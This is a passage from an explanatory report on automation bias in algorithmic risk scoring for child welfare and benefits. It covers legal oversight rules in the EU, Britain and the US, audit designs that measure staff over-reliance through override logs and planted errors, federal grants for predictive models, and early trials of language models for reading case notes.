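None of these studies recorded whether staff checked a score before following it. Deference to a default could explain the narrower gap among high-scoring reports in Allegheny, but so could staff reading every family's file more carefully when scores were high. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between individual screeners after the launch, which fits either explanation. Some of the 29 screeners had handled only about 20 reports in one of the periods, too few to measure those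 screeners' individual gaps reliably.

If deference narrowed the gap, it did so by making staff treat families with the same high score more alike, which reduces only the bias that enters at screening. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) used the nearly random assignment of screeners and investigators to trace where unwarranted racial gaps in foster placement arise. According to Eiermann, they attribute 19% of those gaps to screening and 81% to investigators' decisions. A screening default could therefore directly remove at most the 19%.

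A default also can't correct unequal reporting. About 13.5% of Allegheny's residents are Black, but more than half of the county's reports involve a Black child. Greater need and biased callers may each explain part of the difference. Suppose people report 350 Black children and 100 white children from populations of equal size, roughly the ratio that the 2010 study found in the county. If staff screen in 50% of the Black children and 43% of the white children, they investigate 175 Black children and 43 white children. If a default closes that gap by lowering the rate for Black children to 43%, staff still investigate about 150 Black children, compared with 43 white children.

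## Can human review be made to catch wrong scores?

Most rules on automated decisions depend on an official noticing when the system is wrong. Officials sometimes notice, mainly when they have information that the system lacks and enough time to use it. The law rarely guarantees either, and agencies rarely measure how many wrong scores their staff catch.

Some scores are wrong because the software used wrong data, as when Allegheny County's lookups returned zero for families with long records. People are a poor safeguard against such errors. Screeners noticed odd scores, but the fault lasted more than two years. A program that recalculated each day's scores from the source records could have found it almost at once. Other scores follow correctly from the records but mislead about a particular family, perhaps because a violent parent has since moved away. An official is more useful here, because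 the caller may have told her something that isn't in any database.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Governments can still authorise such decisions by law if they provide suitable safeguards. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm".

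The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the scoring company would have no duty to. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) takes its title from this conclusion.

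The case concerned a loan, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies to a welfare agency that produces its own scores. But if a central fraud unit sends flags to local offices, and they stop payment almost every time, the court's reasoning suggests that the flag may count as the decision, even though a local official signs the letter. The legal status of a score would then depend on how far staff defer to it, which is hard to prove. A court that looked only at how often officials agree with a score could mistake independent agreement for strong reliance.

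Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system's provider must also help them stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to trust such output too readily. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

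Awareness may not help much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the computer aid's false instructions even though the experimenters had warned them that it could be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. The Act does require the agency using a system to give its overseers training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per case and no share of wrong outputs that they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight remains difficult to define, so an inspector may struggle to show that an agency has failed to provide it.

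These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A city that starts using a fraud model in mid-2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies, unless it significantly changes the design.

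The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### British and American rules for benefits

British law is more permissive. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a rule that generally allows significant automated decisions. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. The 2025 Act also counts a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful"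 involvement, so a decision that a clerk merely clicks to approve should still count as automated.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For benefits, the closest is the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Before an agency cuts someone's payments because of a computer match, it must usually verify the information independently, notify the person, and allow time to contest the finding. This duty is more concrete than an instruction to watch for automation bias, because an auditor can ask what the agency checked. But the act covers matches that involve federal agencies' records, so it may not apply when a state compares only its own files. In 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to provide human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, but the memorandum does not bind the state and county agencies that run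 most child protection.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They fail to recognise an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it they often make the result worse. The policies therefore provide a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

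Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify why one belongs in that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

Field studies partly answer his claim about ability. Allegheny staff screened in many families whose scores were too low, and Larimer teams seem to have chosen better when they could see a score they were free to ignore. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* makes a similar case. It describes screeners as using the algorithm "with caution" and cites evidence that their decisions moved closer to predicted risk after the launch. But closer agreement with the model is not evidence that staff catch its mistakes, and the staff who seemed to correct low scores may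 simply have been reading the file.

Even if staff do catch errors, Green's worry about legitimacy remains. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, for example, defended its biased model by pointing to its human investigators, who had no say in whom the model selected. In such a case, human review can work as intended and still leave the main fault uncorrected. The dispute with Green therefore depends partly on what reviewers are supposed to correct. The field evidence suggests that they can sometimes correct individual decisions, but gives no reason to think they can correct a biased selection.

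### What the reviewer sees, and when

Allegheny's software makes screeners enter a risk rating before they see the score, and Douglas County teams discuss a report before opening its score. Judging first should reduce deference because the official has to examine the case and has her own answer to defend. The experiments mentioned earlier support this, since people followed recommendations more when they saw them before forming a view. But officials may defend a wrong first answer just as hard, which is one possible reason Douglas teams rarely changed their minds. Judging first is still worthwhile because it also creates a record of the official's independent view.

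Access to raw records lets staff find earlier reports that the software failed to count. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it helped Allegheny staff avoid errors, but no study has tested this by giving some workers access and withholding it from others. Access helps only if staff use it, and most Allegheny screeners said they seldom went back to the records after a high score. Showing the main inputs next to the score might prompt them to check. A screener who remembers a family's four earlier reports would notice the error if the display showed "earlier reports: 0". But screeners might also trust the display and stop reading the records, so an agency should test it first.

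If an agency uses a score only to choose which cases to examine, it can hide the score from the reviewer, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with its fraud model for benefit advances. This is probably the most reliable protection against automation bias, but the reviewer loses any help the score might have given.

Time limits what any of these measures can achieve. An official with seven hours for 30 flagged claims has 14 minutes for each, so she can't check them all if checking the payslips takes 20 minutes. Hurried Polish counsellors almost never changed a category, and Larimer's score seemed to help most where teams had talked for longer. Neither result isolates the effect of time, because the Polish staff also faced pressure not to make changes and the Larimer teams talked longest about difficult cases. But a manager can work out from caseloads alone whether staff have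 time for a proper check.

### Approval, colleagues and training

Requiring a supervisor to approve each override is meant to stop staff from dismissing correct scores on a whim. It may have helped narrow the racial gap among high-scoring reports in Allegheny. But it doesn't help staff catch wrong scores, and it discourages them from overriding those they do catch. Staff in Allegheny and Poland sometimes accepted results they thought were wrong. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking workers for a one-line reason whether they follow or override the score, and by having supervisors review some of the decisions that followed it. No welfare agency described here has tested that arrangement.

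A group is more likely than one person to include someone who can tell that a score is wrong. One caseworker may recognise the family, and another may know that the model has no data on a new injury. The Colorado trials show that teams can resist scores, but both compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, so they can't show whether teams catch more errors than individuals. Team members can also reassure each other, as those in Douglas County seem to have done when a score matched their view.

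In principle, training works best when it covers a tool's known mistakes instead of just warning staff that computers can be wrong. Some staff in Allegheny and Douglas counties misunderstood what raised a score, which could lead them to dismiss a correct one. A trainer could show staff ten closed cases in which the model was badly wrong and explain what information the model lacked in each. There is good evidence that staff misunderstand their tools, but none yet from a welfare agency that such training helps them catch more errors.

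### Planted errors

Airport security services test baggage screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto real X-rays. A child-protection agency could similarly test its reviewers by showing them wrong scores. Changing a real family's score would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues observe, but the agency could use invented families or cases it closed years ago.

An agency could test whether workers catch wrong scores by giving each worker 20 old cases in a training version of the software and altering the score in five. It knows which scores are wrong, so it can count how many the worker follows. Some of the altered scores should be too high and some too low, because staff in Allegheny seemed better at resisting scores that were too low. The agency also needs a control group that sees the correct scores for the same cases. Otherwise, a worker who would have closed a case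 anyway could appear to have followed an altered low score.

Planting wrong scores in tests would measure over-reliance most directly, and regular tests might also keep staff alert. Workers who know they are being tested will probably check more than usual, so the result is likely to understate everyday over-reliance. An agency could get a more realistic figure by hiding a few invented reports in the normal queue, as long as it stopped them before anyone visited an address. It would also have to weigh the staff time these reports take away from real children.

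### Measuring over-reliance from an override log

An override log records when staff reject a system's recommendation. The log alone gives only an override rate, which is not enough to tell careful staff from careless ones. To estimate over-reliance, an agency also has to audit decisions that followed the score.

In an invented example, a tool recommends investigating 1,000 reports. Staff follow it in 750 and override it in 250. The agency draws 100 reports at random from each group and gives them to experienced reviewers, with the score and the decision removed. The reviewers conclude that 20 of the followed reports and 60 of the overridden ones did not justify an investigation, given the information available at the time. Scaled up to all 1,000 reports, an estimated 150 of the followed reports and 150 of the overridden ones did not justify an investigation.

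| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed it | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Staff overrode it | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Staff followed half of the 300 wrong recommendations. An agency that audited only overrides would learn that 60% of them were justified, but would miss the 150 families it had investigated needlessly. Allegheny's monthly meetings about overrides of high-risk reports had this limitation.

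Some of those 150 mistakes may have had nothing to do with the tool. If the software recorded each worker's view before showing the score, the agency might find that staff had already chosen to investigate in 90 of those cases and switched after seeing the score in the other 60. If everyone who overrode a wrong recommendation had disagreed with it from the start, staff began with the right answer in 210 of the 300 reports and gave it up in 60, an over-reliance rate of 29%. The example of the invented hotline worker at the start uses the same measure.

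With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 20% figure is about eight points, so the true number of wrongly followed recommendations could be from about 90 to 210. The reviewers can also be wrong. Having two of them read each file separately would at least show how often experienced people disagree. The agency should run the same audit on reports that staff closed after a low score, and can reopen a case if the reviewers think a child is in danger.

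For each report, the log would need:

- the worker's first view, locked and timed, and the final decision with the name of whoever made it
- the score or label on the screen, the version of the model and the input values, so that the agency can recalculate the score
- which records the worker opened, and when
- the reason for the decision, including any fact the model did not have

The reasons given for an override help auditors judge whether it was sound. In Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, Alex Jutca, who leads analytics for Allegheny's human services department, gives two examples of good reasons. A teenager may score high because he is likely to end up on juvenile probation, though nobody is mistreating him at home. A family with a clean record may score low even though the new allegation is serious.

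To check for selective adherence, the agency would compare how often staff follow wrong scores about different groups. Detecting even a difference as large as 40% versus 60% takes roughly 100 wrong scores from each group. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers would have to read more than 300 files per group to find that many. A small county would need several years of cases or a joint audit with its neighbours.

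### Public registers

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register could help a claimant's lawyer or an ombudsman find a fault that affects many people, though it can't help an official with the case in front of her. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the register of a Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises the caseworkers who make the decisions.

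The register listed Avola's data sources and legal basis, described the caseworker's discretion and explained how to complain. De Troya and colleagues held interviews and workshops with eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including a gradual decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. These were possible failures that the researchers had not observed. De Troya and colleagues also cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

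Registers may have more effect inside the agency, since staff have to list their systems and assess the risks before publishing an entry. Outsiders would learn more about human review if entries included the results of audits like the one above, because the statement "a caseworker makes the final decision" is true whether an office catches most wrong results or none.

### Federal money for more risk scores

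These questions are becoming more pressing in the United States, where the federal child welfare agency, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), now promotes predictive risk models. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF roundtable in December 2025, but only four of the states represented had counties that used such models. Idaho was then preparing a statewide tool that would show risk scores to hotline workers and supervisors.

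*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, a brief that the Administration for Children and Families published in March 2026, describes the checklists most agencies use as slow, open to human influence and barely predictive, and the models as more accurate and consistent. It also says that randomised trials and other studies indicate a "potential" to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. That describes the trials fairly if the emphasis stays on "potential", because the fall in injuries in Larimer was not conclusive and none of the trials tested a strong default, which a state might choose to add.

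FREOPP, a think tank that advocates for Allegheny's tool, reports that it "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. These events are rare, so a change in their number is weak evidence about the tool unless a comparison group rules out chance and other causes.

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) followed the brief with $6 million for pilots. Its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten awards of up to $600,000 for three-year projects. In August, ACF awarded the money to eight states (Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas), the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making", according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics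 in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Other states can start without a grant, because the federal government will pay half of certain costs.

The notice requires each agency to monitor its model and explain how it will re-examine the weights, check whether its risk thresholds suit local conditions, allow "clinical overrides" and fit the tool into existing practice. Agencies do not have to check whether staff follow wrong scores, and could meet all these requirements by reporting an override rate. The notice also bars spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, to the extent the law permits, although it calls for applicants to show experience with equity and "bias mitigation". An agency that wanted to test for selective adherence by race might not know whether the grant would cover it.

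The grantees can still do better than the minimum. Nebraska plans to build and maintain its own platform, train staff and evaluate the results, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). An agency that controls its own software can record staff's first views and save input values from the first day. If it started later, it would have no baseline. An internal ACF report also cautions that the tools need feedback loops and can't replace a strong workforce, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

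### Language models in casework

Agencies have also begun to try language models, which can read the case notes that most risk models ignore. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open too long. They used Llama 3.1, which they could run locally to protect privacy, to find notes related to the goals in a family's service plan. If a plan said that a father should learn to control his anger, for example, the model would look for signs of progress in later notes.

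The tools could help show whether a case was progressing or had drifted from the plan. They failed to detect developments that required a social worker's judgement, where staff would most have wanted help. The study tested what the models found in the notes, so it can't show whether caseworkers would have relied on a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models may well miss less.

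Evidence on reliance in welfare offices is still mostly anecdotal. In one example, a British social worker caught a wrong summary by reading it. An override log won't capture this kind of error, because a summary contains no recommendation for the worker to reject. The agency would have to record whether workers opened the original notes before using the summary. It could also plant errors in summaries of closed cases, such as leaving out a child's allergy or a father's release from prison, and count how many workers notice. If better models make such omissions rare, staff will have less practice spotting them, and the tests will need more cases to measure whether they still can.
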